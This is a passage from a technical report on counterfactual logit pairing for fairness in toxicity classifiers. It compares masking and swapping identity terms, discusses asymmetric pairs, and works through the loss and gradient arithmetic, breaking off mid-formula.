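Klu and Sethi tested several ways of finding real mentions of identity, using human labels on comments from news sites as the standard. One of their filters analyses the grammar of the sentence and keeps a word only if it modifies a noun for a person. Their results for race, nationality and ethnicity show what the filter gains and loses:

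| Method | Wrongly marked | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Any matching string of letters | 24,665 | 10 |
| Whole words, in any listed form | 4,523 | 27 |
| Whole words, reduced to their dictionary form | 4,079 | 32 |
| The same, with the person-noun filter | 2,764 | 586 |
| A model trained to recognise identity terms | 3,421 | 38 |

Adding the filter to dictionary-form matching removed 1,315 false alarms but lost 554 real mentions. Such a rule rejects "gay" in "gay marriage", for example, because a marriage is not a person. The trained model did best overall, but only slightly better than plain word matching. Klu and Sethi recommend plain word matching as the most practical method.

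Whether false matches or missed mentions matter more depends on whether the program masks or swaps terms. If it masks "black" in "a black car", the penalty pushes the classifier to give equal scores to two sentences that should score alike anyway. If it swaps the word, the classifier trains on "a Jewish car". The penalty doesn't cover missed mentions. Plain matching is therefore reasonable for masking, but a filter that removes false matches is more useful for swapping. In an evaluation, false matches also lower the average gap between paired scores, which can make a classifier look fairer than it is.

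Klu and Sethi also compared three kinds of pairs for training with counterfactual logit pairing, in the set-up of TensorFlow's tutorial. The first deleted words from the tutorial's keyword list, the second deleted terms that their own annotation tool had found, and the third replaced those terms with others. The replacement came from the same identity group and was as unlike the original as possible, judging by word vectors (lists of numbers that represent how a word is used). The table gives the change in flip rate from the original model, in percentage points, so negative numbers are improvements:

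| Pairs used in training | Overall | Black | Homosexual | Gender identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords deleted | +0.37 | +0.27 | −0.30 | +0.32 |
| Annotated terms deleted | +0.08 | −0.09 | −0.74 | 0.00 |
| Annotated terms replaced | +0.34 | +0.36 | −0.30 | +0.26 |

Deleting annotated terms did best in every column, which Klu and Sethi attribute to the wider coverage of their lexicon. But none of the three reduced the overall flip rate, and every difference is smaller than one percentage point. The test pairs were made by deleting keywords, so the classifier trained on replacements was also tested on a type of edit it had not seen in training. The comparison gives some support for using a better list, but little evidence on whether deletion is better than replacement.

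### What to put in place of the term

The common edits have different effects on a sentence, as "Some people are gay" shows:

| Edit | Result | Grammar | Length | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Some people are | broken | shorter | incomplete |
| Padding | Some people are PAD | gap at the end | unchanged | incomplete |
| Mask | Some people are MASK | placeholder fills the gap | unchanged | some word is hidden |
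| Common token | Some people are IDENTITY | placeholder fills the gap | unchanged | a group is named, but not which |
| Swap | Some people are straight | intact | unchanged | another group is named |

Deletion works better when the term is an optional adjective. For example, "my gay neighbour" becomes "my neighbour", which is ordinary English. Kennedy and colleagues hide a word with padding, the filler that brings short texts up to a common length. The mask token comes from BERT's original training, in which the model learned to guess hidden words. The last three edits keep the length only if the replacement has as many tokens as the term.

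A classifier learns the meaning of a shared token such as IDENTITY only from the comments that contain it. In Garg and colleagues' blindness experiment, the token alone received a toxicity score of 0.54, and "Some people are IDENTITY" received 0.61. The versions of that sentence with "gay" and "straight" therefore received the same score, but a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged both as toxic.

Greco and colleagues tried other edits, but used them to rewrite the training data rather than to build pairs. Replacing a term with a more general word, such as "dog" with "animal", keeps the sentence readable. Replacing it with one of its nearest neighbours in meaning is riskier for this purpose, because a close neighbour of "gay" may well be "homosexual", which names the same group.

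Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) make the most detailed case for masking in *COFT*, a method for language models. At each step of an answer, COFT computes the model's next-token scores for both the original prompt and a masked copy, then moves the original prompt's scores towards the masked copy's. It replaces a term of k tokens with k mask tokens, so "Middle Eastern" becomes two masks if it consists of two tokens.

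Fayyazi and colleagues reject three alternatives. Deleting the term changes the syntax and shifts every later word to a new position, which affects how the model relates the words to one another. Swapping the term brings in a new group instead of removing the old one. Using a single mask for a longer term shows where the term was but still shifts the later words, so the two sets of scores no longer refer to the same positions. This last reason is weaker for a classifier, which gives one score for the whole text, but the classifier may still react to the difference in length between the two texts.

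Masking can also remove information that the task needs. In "The Jewish holiday begins at sundown", masking "Jewish" hides which holiday the sentence is about. Fayyazi and colleagues suggest exempting such terms or adding a hint after the mask, such as "(a holiday)". The wording of the placeholder made little difference in their tests. Whether it was a mask token, "a person" or "someone", toxicity fell to between 44% and 47% of its original level, and accuracy on other tasks fell by 0.2 to 0.4 points. These figures are for the whole method applied to language models, so they are only indirect evidence about classifiers.

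### How masking relates to swapping

A user who trains with masked pairs usually wants equal scores for different groups, which is a statement about swaps. The two are connected by a short argument. Let x and x′ be two versions of a sentence that differ only in the sensitive term, and let m be the masked text that both become. Suppose that each version scores within ε of the masked text. Then

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ |f(x) − f(m)| + |f(m) − f(x′)| ≤ 2ε.

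If the masked text scores 0.30 and ε is 0.05, for example, the version with "gay" could score 0.35 and the version with "straight" 0.25, but the two scores could not differ by more than 0.10. With 35 terms, 35 comparisons with the masked text limit the difference in all 595 possible swaps.

The converse is false, because all 35 versions could score 0.14 while the masked text scores 0.60. Every swap would then have a difference of zero, and every masked pair a difference of 0.46. Masking is the stricter requirement because the score can't depend on which group a sentence names, or even on whether it names one. This can be too strict for hate speech classification, where "I hate Jews" is hateful because the object is a group of people, but the hidden word in "I hate MASK" could be "Mondays".

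One condition for the 2ε limit is that every version must score close to the masked text, including versions that never occur in the training data. Suppose again that the data contain "Some people are straight" but no harmless sentence about gay people. Swapping the terms creates "Some people are gay" and penalises its high score directly. Masking only ties "Some people are straight" to "Some people are MASK", so any effect on the missing sentence has to come from other comments that contain "gay", most of which are toxic.

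The other condition is that both versions become the same masked text. If they become two different texts, m and m′, the limit is

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ 2ε + |f(m) − f(m′)|,

and the penalty does nothing to keep the last term small. This happens more often than one might expect:

- "An Asian man" and "a Black man" become "an MASK man" and "a MASK man", so the article still distinguishes them.
- Under COFT's rule, terms with different numbers of tokens leave different numbers of masks.
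- "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple" still differ in their last word after the group names have gone.

### When the classifier reacts to the mask

Masked text is unlike anything in an ordinary training set, so a classifier's predictions for a comment and its masked copy may differ partly because of the mask itself, not the loss of the sensitive term.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an extreme example of how masking can produce inputs unlike the training data. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then masks each word to measure how much it mattered. Every masked input is the same single mask token, which never appeared in that training data. The classifier's score for this token depends largely on its starting weights and the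 random seed, and every measured difference includes that score.

To compare edits, Hase and colleagues hid 20%, 50% or 80% of the words in two standard datasets and recorded how far accuracy fell. They reasoned that if two edits hide the same words, the one that lowers accuracy more produces the stranger text. Using the mask token and making the network ignore the hidden positions did best. Compared with the better of these two, deletion lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more, and setting a word's vector to zero by up to 10.5 points more. Averaging over plausible replacement words was regularly more than 10 points worse. Hiding one word in a comment should disturb a classifier much less than hiding half the words, so these figures are a better guide to the ranking of the edits than to the size of the error.

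Their remedy is to add a masked copy of each example to the training data, with the original label. This improved accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points and nearly removed the differences between edits, but lowered accuracy on normal text by an average of 0.7 points.

The finding complicates any comparison between classifiers trained with and without the penalty. The classifier trained with the penalty has seen masked comments and the ordinary one has not, so a smaller gap between its outputs on original and masked comments may partly reflect exposure to the mask. Measuring the gap with swaps avoids this problem, as does including some randomly masked comments in the ordinary classifier's training data.

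Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named the effect *missingness bias* in their study of images, *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. When they blacked out random squares of photographs, a standard classifier increasingly labelled the photographs "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", apparently based on the pattern of black squares. Training on images with half of the squares missing reduced the bias. Jain and colleagues assumed that text is an easier case because words can be removed, but Hase and colleagues' results for deletion suggest that removing words is not neutral either.

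Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, extended the work to a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, by replacing words in medical exam questions with a placeholder. They measure the bias by how far masking shifts the overall share of each answer, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the shares stay the same. If a toxicity classifier flagged 10% of comments and 20% of their randomly masked copies, the divergence would be

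0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.044.

Training on masked inputs left a divergence of only 0.0007 on brain scans but 0.17 on one set of exam questions. Sridhar and colleagues instead leave the model unchanged and fit a linear correction to its output scores, so that the corrected answer for a masked input matches the model's answer for the original. This takes much less compute than retraining and often worked as well or better.

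Anyone who uses this correction in a fairness test has to fit it on pairs in which the masked words are chosen at random. If the masked words were sensitive terms, the correction would learn to cancel the difference that the test is meant to find.

Masking random words also provides a control. In the hate speech data of *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, masking a random token changed the predicted label 1.8% of the time on average, and masking the suspect tokens changed it substantially more often. If masking sensitive terms changed the predicted label no more often than masking random words, the changes would be poor evidence that the classifier relies on those terms.

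### Texts with several sensitive terms

The sentence "Christians go to church" causes the same difficulty for masking as for swapping. Masking only the group name leaves "church" visible, and masking both words leaves "MASK go to MASK", which could be about almost anything. Klu and Sethi's lexicon does not cover associated words such as "temple", so changing those words requires another list.

*Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (Lohia, 2022) provides such a list for age, disability, race, nationality, gender and religion, with replacements for each word. The method finds every listed word in a text and replaces the words one at a time and in combination. "She is going to church" becomes "He is going to church", "She is going to temple" and "He is going to temple". Some words must change together to keep the sentence grammatical, as when "He and his friends" becomes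 "She and her friends". A grammar checker and language models then filter out unrealistic results.

A text with k listed words, each with one replacement, has 2^k − 1 altered copies, or 15 for four words. Lohia reduces this number by splitting a sentence into independent clauses and changing words in only one clause at a time. "She is going to church, a white guy will be there too" has two listed words in each clause, so it produces 3 + 3 = 6 copies instead of 15.

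Lohia measures bias by the share of texts for which *at least one* copy changes the predicted class, so this share rises with the number of copies. If each copy had an independent 5% chance of changing the class, a text with one copy would count as biased 5% of the time and a text with six copies 26% of the time. A higher share than with single swaps is therefore not enough to show that the extra copies are better tests.

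Lohia also proposes replacing words identified as important by explanation methods with their opposites. This turns "He is a polite white man" into "She is a rude black woman" but keeps the original label. Penalising the difference between the predictions for these two sentences would teach a toxicity classifier to ignore rudeness.

Masking one term at a time can miss a classifier's reliance on sensitive terms when a text contains more than one. Suppose a classifier scores a text 0.7 if it contains "gay" or "Muslim", and 0.1 otherwise. In "my gay Muslim neighbour", masking either word alone makes no difference to the score because the other word remains. The score falls to 0.1, a difference of 0.6, only when both words are masked together.

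Fayyazi and colleagues compared these options on questions that combine gender and race, taken from BBQ, a test of stereotypes in question answering. Masking both attributes in the same copy reduced bias most and needed only one extra run of the model, while masking one attribute at a time reduced it least. A third version, which made a separate masked copy for each attribute and accepted only words that were plausible under all of them, was slower and slightly more cautious.

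## Cases where the prediction should change

A pair is unsuitable for the penalty if its two sentences deserve different scores, even when both are grammatical and differ only in the sensitive term. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals (*asymmetric pairs* in this report). Their example is "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". People on internet forums often use "gay" as an insult but rarely use "straight" as one, so a toxicity classifier should score the sentence with "gay" higher.

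The prediction may also need to change when a stereotype targets only one group. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (Wang, 2025) criticises a test set that inserts every group into every stereotype. The test set turns "Women should not be in the STEM fields" into the same sentence about Asians, which matches no common stereotype and may contradict one. A classifier that detects stereotypes should treat the two sentences differently, but a toxicity classifier might reasonably flag both, since each would exclude a group from a profession. Whether the prediction should change therefore depends on what the classifier is supposed to detect.

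Masking also creates asymmetric pairs, such as "I hate Jews" and "I hate MASK". Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) describe such cases with two measures in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*. In "I hate women", the word "women" should be *necessary* for a hate speech prediction but not *sufficient*, because mentioning women is not hateful in itself. They estimate necessity by how often replacing the word changes the prediction, and sufficiency by how often the prediction stays the same when other words change.

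Their tests on six classifiers show why both necessity and sufficiency matter. In one classifier, "Muslims" had a sufficiency of 0.81, and the classifier flagged 78% of neutral or supportive statements about Muslims. For "women", the figures were 0.29 and 2%. In another classifier, trained to detect abuse in general, "women" had a necessity of only 0.54, and the classifier flagged 37% of the insults aimed at objects such as cauliflower. Penalising the difference between "I hate women" and "I hate MASK" lowers necessity, which a hate speech classifier needs. The penalty is safer on a sentence such as "I live with two women", where mentioning women should not change the prediction.

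### How equal scores can let an insult through

Suppose a classifier correctly gives "That's so gay" a score of 0.9 and "That's so straight" 0.1. The logits are 2.2 and −2.2, so with λ = 1 the penalty adds 4.4 to the loss. Other comments containing "straight" are mostly harmless, which keeps the score of "That's so straight" low. Training can then lower the score of "That's so gay" to 0.1, which raises the ordinary loss on that sentence by 2.2 but removes the 4.4 penalty. The classifier now misses the insult, and the people who see it include the gay readers the method is meant to protect.

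A weaker penalty does less damage. Lowering the logit of a toxic sentence by a small amount δ raises the ordinary loss by (1 − p)δ, where p is the sentence's current score, and reduces the penalty by λδ. With λ = 1 the reduction is always larger than the increase, but with λ = 0.05 the two are equal at a score of 0.95. This calculation considers one sentence in isolation and holds the score of its masked copy fixed.

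### Applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments

Garg and colleagues expected asymmetric pairs to be rarer among non-toxic comments. Most swaps make a comment harmless if it is toxic only because it attacks a particular group, whereas a harmless comment produces an asymmetric pair only in the few cases where the swap creates an attack. They therefore trained a variant that applies the penalty only to comments labelled non-toxic, hoping to let the scores of toxic comments change when the term is swapped.

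The table shows the token fairness gap on *toxic* comments, where a remedy for asymmetric pairs should preserve some of the difference:

| Training | Gap, 35 training terms | Gap, held-out terms |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.241 | 0.071 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 0.155 | 0.057 |
| Penalty on all comments, λ = 0.05 | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Penalty on all comments, λ = 1 | 0.010 | 0.058 |
| Penalty on non-toxic comments only, λ = 1 | 0.029 | 0.068 |

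The variant removed nearly all of the gap on toxic comments, although it applied the penalty only to non-toxic ones. Garg and colleagues attribute this to the network's embeddings, the vectors it uses to represent words. If the embeddings of "gay" and "straight" are nearly the same, the network can hardly distinguish the two words in any comment, toxic or not. They measured the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the sensitive terms, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. It was 0.25 without a penalty. With λ = 5, it was 0.87 under the full penalty and 0.81 when the penalty covered only non-toxic comments.

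The results for held-out terms fit this explanation. Training did not pull their embeddings together, and the variant barely changed their gap. Garg and colleagues concluded that the variant was no better than the ordinary penalty.

Many toxic comments remain toxic after a swap, so a small gap on toxic comments is not in itself a fault. Garg and colleagues' error analysis is more informative. They compared the ordinary classifier with one trained with the full penalty at λ = 5, using toxic comments that contain sensitive terms. The penalised classifier missed 83 comments that the ordinary one caught, and one of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric pair. It also caught 20 comments that the ordinary one missed, none of which had an asymmetric pair.

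Asymmetric pairs therefore account for about a third of the new misses. Even excluding them perfectly might leave most of the other 56 misses, probably because the sensitive term had helped the classifier recognise attacks, including some that would be just as toxic against another group. *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!* (2024) similarly criticises penalties on loaded words for losing accuracy by discarding the useful part of the signal.

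The rule also applies the penalty to some asymmetric pairs. For example, a harmless comment about "black power" qualifies, but swapping the term produces "white power".

### Leaving insults off the list

A simpler precaution is to keep insults out of the list of sensitive terms. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, sort the words that toxicity classifiers react to into three groups:

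- descriptive mentions of minorities, such as "gay", "female" and "Muslim"
- mentions that may be offensive, including slurs and reclaimed slurs such as "queer"
- swear words that name no group

Only the descriptive mentions belong on the penalty's list of terms. When Zhou and colleagues used a different training method to make a classifier rely less on swear words, its accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%, so offensive words carry information needed for accurate classification.

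Kennedy and colleagues' results suggest that penalising identity terms can leave a hate speech classifier's reliance on slurs mostly intact. They ranked words by their importance to the classifier before and after adding the penalty. The same racial slur ranked first both times, while "muslim" fell 1,855 places and "jews" fell 773. A slur for Jews fell 90 places, so the penalty may also affect related words.

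Slurs are also hard to swap. HateCheck, the test suite that Wang and Song used, has 553 templates that name a target group, but 132 of them do not exist in the same form for all seven groups. Of these, 81 test reclaimed slurs and 30 test slurs that have another meaning. Leaving such words off the list avoids the need to invent counterparts, but it does not help with "That's so gay", because "gay" is a neutral description in other sentences.

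### Using a language model to choose the swaps

Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, choose swaps by context. They consider a post demanding that "mexicans" go back to their countries. Replacing the word with "Hispanics" should preserve the hate speech label, but replacing it with "women" should not. Their filter uses GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate how natural each version sounds:

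1. Replace the group term in a post with each of the other terms on a list of 77.
2. Calculate the log-likelihood of the original and of every copy by adding up log P(word | preceding words) over the text.
3. Keep a copy only if it is at least as likely as the original.
4. Apply the logit penalty to the original and the copies that remain.

The filter would drop "That's so straight" as a copy of "That's so gay", because it is presumably less likely than the original. But if the training data contain "That's so straight", the copy "That's so gay" is more likely than the original and passes the filter. Likelihood also depends on how common a group's name is, regardless of whether the two sentences deserve the same label.

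The researchers checked the filter on posts from Gab. They took 500 posts in which the original term was the most likely one, which suggests a stereotype, and guessed the missing term from four options correctly 74.9% of the time, against 25% by chance. They then chose which of two swaps better preserved a post's meaning, and agreed with the model 63.1% of the time, against 50% by chance. This second task is closer to what the filter has to do, and the agreement is modest.

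The table compares BERT-based classifiers. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags. The logit difference comes from neutral templates, on which scores should match.

| Training | F1, Gab | F1, Stormfront | Logit difference, Gab | Logit difference, Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 73.3 | 78.5 | 1.99 | 1.16 |
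| Penalty on non-hateful posts only | 70.0 | 77.6 | 1.98 | 0.98 |
| Penalty with random words swapped in | 66.5 | 80.6 | 1.24 | 0.99 |
| Penalty with the likelihood filter | 73.3 | 82.0 | 0.87 | 0.53 |

The filter did best in every column, tying with ordinary training for F1 on Gab. On Stormfront, swapping in random words also beat ordinary training, so some of the filter's improvement there may not come from choosing the right pairs. On a separate set of stereotyped sentences, the filter reduced the logit difference on Gab from 2.22 to 0.75. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues count this as an improvement, but if a stereotype deserves a higher score when it names its usual target, the reduction may be the same side effect that Garg and colleagues found on toxic comments.

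A newer option is to ask a language model for suitable copies. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) includes a prompt for seven versions of a sentence that name other groups "without changing the level of toxicity". This covers more than single-word swaps but relies on the language model to judge toxicity.

### Learning from human judgements

Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, asked people which pairs should match and trained a second classifier to predict their answers. They proceeded in four steps:

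1. They generated 100,000 pairs from online comments by replacing words, by using a model that rewrites mentions of groups, and by prompting GPT-3.
2. Crowdworkers judged whether a content moderator should treat the two comments alike. Over six rounds, the researchers asked about the pairs on which the second classifier was least certain, and collected 5,490 usable judgements.
3. They obtained two more opinions on each of 500 pairs that seemed likely to be mislabelled. The majority verdict changed from "treat alike" to "treat differently" for 47% of them.
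4. They used the second classifier to remove asymmetric pairs, then trained a toxicity classifier with the logit penalty on the rest.

The second classifier learned to reject some subtle cases, such as a pair in which "You boys don't go fishing" became "You Hindus don't go fishing", which readers could take as mocking.

But the second classifier missed most asymmetric pairs. In a test set of 500 pairs, annotators thought that 78.8% should match. At the standard threshold, the classifier kept 95.5% of those pairs and removed only 28.6% of the asymmetric ones, so filtering would reduce the share of asymmetric pairs from 21% to about 17%. A stricter threshold removed 46.6% of the asymmetric pairs, which would reduce their share to about 14%, but it also removed 13% of the pairs that should match.

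Unsurprisingly, filtering made little difference to the toxicity classifier. Its balanced accuracy was 85.9% with or without the filter. With filtering, it gave both comments the same verdict in 97.4% of the pairs that people thought should match, compared with 96.5% without, a difference within the margin of error. Filtering helped more when the researchers added 10,000 bad pairs, each combining a toxic comment with an unrelated harmless one. Balanced accuracy was then 79.3% with the filter and 71.1% without it, though the unfiltered result varied widely between runs.

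The human judgements also suggest a simpler precaution, which is to swap terms only within a category. In a separate study of 720 pairs, Dorner and colleagues swapped only men with women, Christians with Muslims, and Black with white people. Majorities thought that at least 93% of these pairs should get the same prediction, whichever method had produced them. The share was lower for the 500 test pairs, which included swaps between unrelated categories, such as "boys" and "Hindus". The two studies also differed in other ways.

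### Whether equal treatment is the right target

These remedies treat asymmetric pairs as exceptions to a rule of equal treatment. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that fairness itself sometimes requires a system to recognise differences between groups. Some differences are factual. For example, US law makes men but not women subject to a military draft. Other differences depend on values. Wang and colleagues hold that calling a Muslim person a terrorist is more harmful than calling a girl one, because it repeats a stereotype.

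They argue that equal treatment became the standard partly because it is easy to measure. A swap test such as the token fairness gap requires no knowledge of history or context. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded a model for ignoring group differences.

Their own benchmark has 16,000 multiple-choice questions. The correct answer singles out a group in half of them and treats the groups alike in the other half. *Difference awareness* is the share of questions in the first half that a model answers correctly. *Contextual awareness* is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of times the model wrongly singles out a group in the second half. A model that always singles out a group, and picks the right one whenever there is one, scores 1 for difference awareness but 0.5 for contextual awareness.

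Two models that scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests rarely exceeded 0.75 on difference awareness or contextual awareness. Prompting models to avoid bias nearly always reduced difference awareness. Prompting them to notice differences increased it but lowered contextual awareness.

One set of questions resembles the pairs used for the penalty. It asks whether "What do Africans do to buy food? Take loans" is more harmful than the same joke about Europeans, and counts "yes" as correct. Wang and colleagues accept that users may reject this value judgement. They add that moderators often decide how urgently to review a comment as well as whether to delete it, so relative harm matters even if both comments break the rules. Forcing the two comments to have equal scores would remove the information about which is more harmful.

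### The case for a strict rule

Allowing different scores requires someone to decide when a difference is justified, and language models do this unreliably. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3-8B whether answering a question correctly required recognising a group difference. It answered yes for 88.6% of the questions, though yes was correct for 50.2%, and it was right on only 11.3% of those that called for equal treatment. Further training raised its accuracy on those questions to 72.6%, but the first stage of training made some explanations worse. In one example, the model correctly answered that a Catholic diocese could prefer Catholics when hiring a director of religious education, but gave the reason that Catholics have superior moral understanding. A repair stage reduced the number of such explanations by 72.6%.

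Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, had models decide whether a difference mattered before answering the question. This gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test set, but the initial decisions were still poor. On test sets where a difference mattered in exactly half the cases, the share that Kimi-K2.6 classified that way ranged from 0.05% to 98.9%. Supplying the correct initial decision barely changed the final answers on two of the four test sets.

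Such errors can also consistently disadvantage one group. Wang and Song compared the reasons that models gave for different verdicts on the same template. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed hate speech about women, it described the statement as personal or as not targeting a group, but cited protected status when the same words concerned another group. A written definition that did not mention immigration status raised Hy4's excess rate of missed hate speech about immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 percentage points.

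Dorner and colleagues found substantial disagreement among their crowdworkers about when equal treatment is needed. The crowdworkers were mostly American and were not experts in discrimination law. The researchers suggest either taking a majority vote or requiring equal treatment whenever at least one participant thinks it necessary. The second rule is easy to check and leaves less room for a labeller's prejudice, but it will sometimes require the classifier to treat an insult and a harmless sentence the same way.

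The best compromise is to make equal treatment the default and exclude only clear exceptions. Excluding some pairs need not widen the prediction gap much. When Garg and colleagues left every toxic comment out of the penalty, the gap on non-toxic comments was 0.012, compared with 0.007 when the penalty covered all comments. Excluding disputed pairs is riskier, because the disputes may cluster around one group. If labellers often regard hostility towards women as personal, dropping every disputed pair would remove the penalty where it is most needed.

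### A decision procedure for one pair

The following procedure combines these precautions:

1. Define the label in writing, including which groups it covers.
2. Check that the term describes a group in both sentences. If it serves as an insult or has an unrelated meaning in either, leave the pair out.
3. Have people who know the groups concerned label the two sentences separately, without seeing them side by side.
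4. If the labels agree, apply the penalty. If they clearly differ, leave the pair out and add the copy to the training data with its own label.
5. If the labellers disagree about either sentence, apply the penalty by default and record the dispute.

Applied to four sentences, it gives these results:

| Original | Copy | Reason | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" | Both are harmless | Apply the penalty |
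| "That's so gay" | "That's so straight" | "Gay" serves as an insult | Leave the pair out |
| A harmless comment about "black power" | The same comment about "white power" | The copy contains a white supremacist slogan | Leave the pair out and label the copy toxic |
| "I really can't stand women like you" | "I really can't stand trans people like you" | Labellers may disagree about whether the original is personal | Apply the penalty by default |

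In the last case, the result depends on the original's label. HateCheck labels both sentences hateful. If the training data also label the original hateful, the ordinary loss pushes the shared score up. If they label it harmless, the penalty could teach the classifier to miss the attack on trans people as well.

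## Writing the loss and training with it

After the user has decided which pairs should score alike, the training code turns each pair into a number and adds it to the loss. What the classifier learns depends on how the code measures the difference between the pair's scores, how much weight it gives that difference, and whether it masks a word in one context or in many.

### The full objective

Write g(x) for the classifier's logit on a text x, f(x) = σ(g(x)) for its probability, y for the label and J for the ordinary loss. In counterfactual logit pairing, Garg and colleagues minimise

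Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ E|g(x) − g(x′)|.

Both sums run over the training texts. E is the equally weighted average over the copies x′ in Φ(x), the set of swapped versions of x. A text without a listed term has no copies and adds nothing to the second sum.

With 35 training terms, a text that contains one of them has 34 possible copies, each with a different term substituted, and running the classifier on all of them would be slow. Garg and colleagues therefore draw one copy at random each time. This makes individual updates noisier but leaves the objective unchanged, because the loss averaged over many draws equals the average over all the copies. If a text contains several listed terms, they replace each one with another term chosen at random.

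The copy appears only in the second sum, so the objective compares its score with the original's score, not with a label. Counterfactual augmentation instead trains on the copy as a labelled example, without comparing the two scores. A user can combine the two methods by adding a label for the copy to this objective.

### The training loop

One round of training has these steps:

1. Draw a batch of labelled texts, for example 32.
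2. For each text that contains a listed term, make one copy by masking the term or swapping in a random other term. Skip pairs that deserve different scores.
3. Run the texts and their copies through the same network and record the logits.
4. Add up the ordinary loss over the original texts, add up the differences between paired logits, and divide both sums by the number of texts.
5. Multiply the second result by λ and add it to the first.
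6. Compute the gradient of the total, which gives the effect of a small change in each internal weight, and move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the total.
7. Draw the next batch and make new copies.

The divisor in step 4 affects how strongly a given λ weights the penalty. If one text in twenty contains a listed term, dividing the differences by the number of pairs instead of the number of texts makes the penalty twenty times as large.

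Suppose the classifier wrongly gives a harmless comment a score of 0.98. The logit is 3.89 and the cross-entropy is −ln(0.02) = 3.91. If the masked copy has a logit of 0 (a score of 0.5) and λ = 1, the penalty is 3.89 and the total loss is 7.80.

To follow the update, treat the two logits as numbers that training can move freely. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to a logit is the score minus the label, here 0.98 − 0. The penalty adds 1 for the higher logit and −1 for the lower one. A step of 0.1 against the gradient gives:

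| | Original comment | Masked copy |
|---|---|---|
| Logit before | 3.89 | 0 |
| Gradient of the ordinary loss | 0.98 | 0 |
| Gradient of the penalty | 1 | −1 |
| Logit after | 3.69 | 0.10 |
| Score after | 0.976 | 0.525 |

The difference falls from 3.89 to 3.59. Without the penalty it would have fallen only to 3.79. A real network uses the same weights to compute the logits for both texts, so the logits don't move independently.

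The update also raised the copy's score, although the comment is harmless. A user who trusts the masked score more than the original one can *stop the gradient* through the copy, which holds the copy's logit fixed so that only the original's moves. This can do harm with swaps. If the original is "Some people are straight" and the copy is "Some people are gay", the copy has the wrong score, and stopping its gradient would raise the harmless original's score without lowering the copy's. Garg and colleagues' objective lets both logits move, which is the safer default for swaps.

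The main drawback is the extra runs during training. Making one masked copy per text at most doubles the computation, and texts without a listed term need no copy. Kennedy and colleagues mask each listed term in a post separately. Their training took 12 minutes 36 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training data) instead of 5 minutes 1 second, but used only 3% more memory. The finished classifier runs at its usual speed.

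### How to measure the difference

The penalty could also compare probabilities instead of logits. The choice matters most near 0 and 1, where the sigmoid is flat. Scores of 0.999 and 0.99 differ by only 0.009 in probability, but by 2.31 in logits. The table compares four measures on three pairs. The last measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, takes the average M of two probability distributions P and Q, then averages the Kullback–Leibler divergences of P and Q from M. It never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69.

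| Scores | Difference in logits | Squared difference in logits | Difference in probability | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 and 0.50 | 3.89 | 15.15 | 0.48 | 0.177 |
| 0.999 and 0.99 | 2.31 | 5.34 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

The second pair is much further apart than the third in logits, but closer together in probabilities. A penalty on logits is therefore larger for pairs like the second, where the difference rarely affects a decision.

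The gradients are a reason to penalise differences in logits, however. A small change in a logit changes the probability p by p(1 − p) times as much, which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only 0.02 at 0.98. For the pair in the worked example, a penalty on probabilities would therefore have a gradient about thirteen times as large for the masked copy's logit as for the wrongly scored comment's. It would mostly raise the copy's score instead of correcting the comment's.

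Squaring the difference makes the penalty act mainly on the pairs that differ most and do little to reduce small differences. The gradient of d² is 2d, which is 7.78 for a difference of 3.89 but only 0.2 for a difference of 0.1. The gradient of an absolute difference is 1 whatever its size, so the penalty keeps reducing the difference at full strength until it reaches zero, although with steps of a fixed size the logits then jump back and forth around that point. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018), the work on images from which Garg and colleagues took the method, used squared differences and suggested two alternatives, absolute differences and the Huber loss, which is squared for small differences and linear for large ones.

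### Masking a word in one context or in many

Kennedy and colleagues compared two ways of measuring a term's contribution to a hate speech score. *Occlusion* (OC) replaces the term with padding in its own sentence and records the change in the logit g, φ = g(x) − g(x without the term). The training loss is the ordinary loss plus α Σ φ², where the sum is over the listed terms in the text and α is the penalty weight. This is prediction-difference regularisation with masked pairs and a squared difference.

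*Sampling and occlusion* (SOC) measures the same change in several contexts. A language model rewrites the words around the term, the classifier scores each version with and without the term, and φ is the average change in score. During training, Kennedy and colleagues used five samples and a window of five words.

A toy model illustrates how the two penalties differ. Let the logit be

g = b + w·i + v·c + u·i·c,

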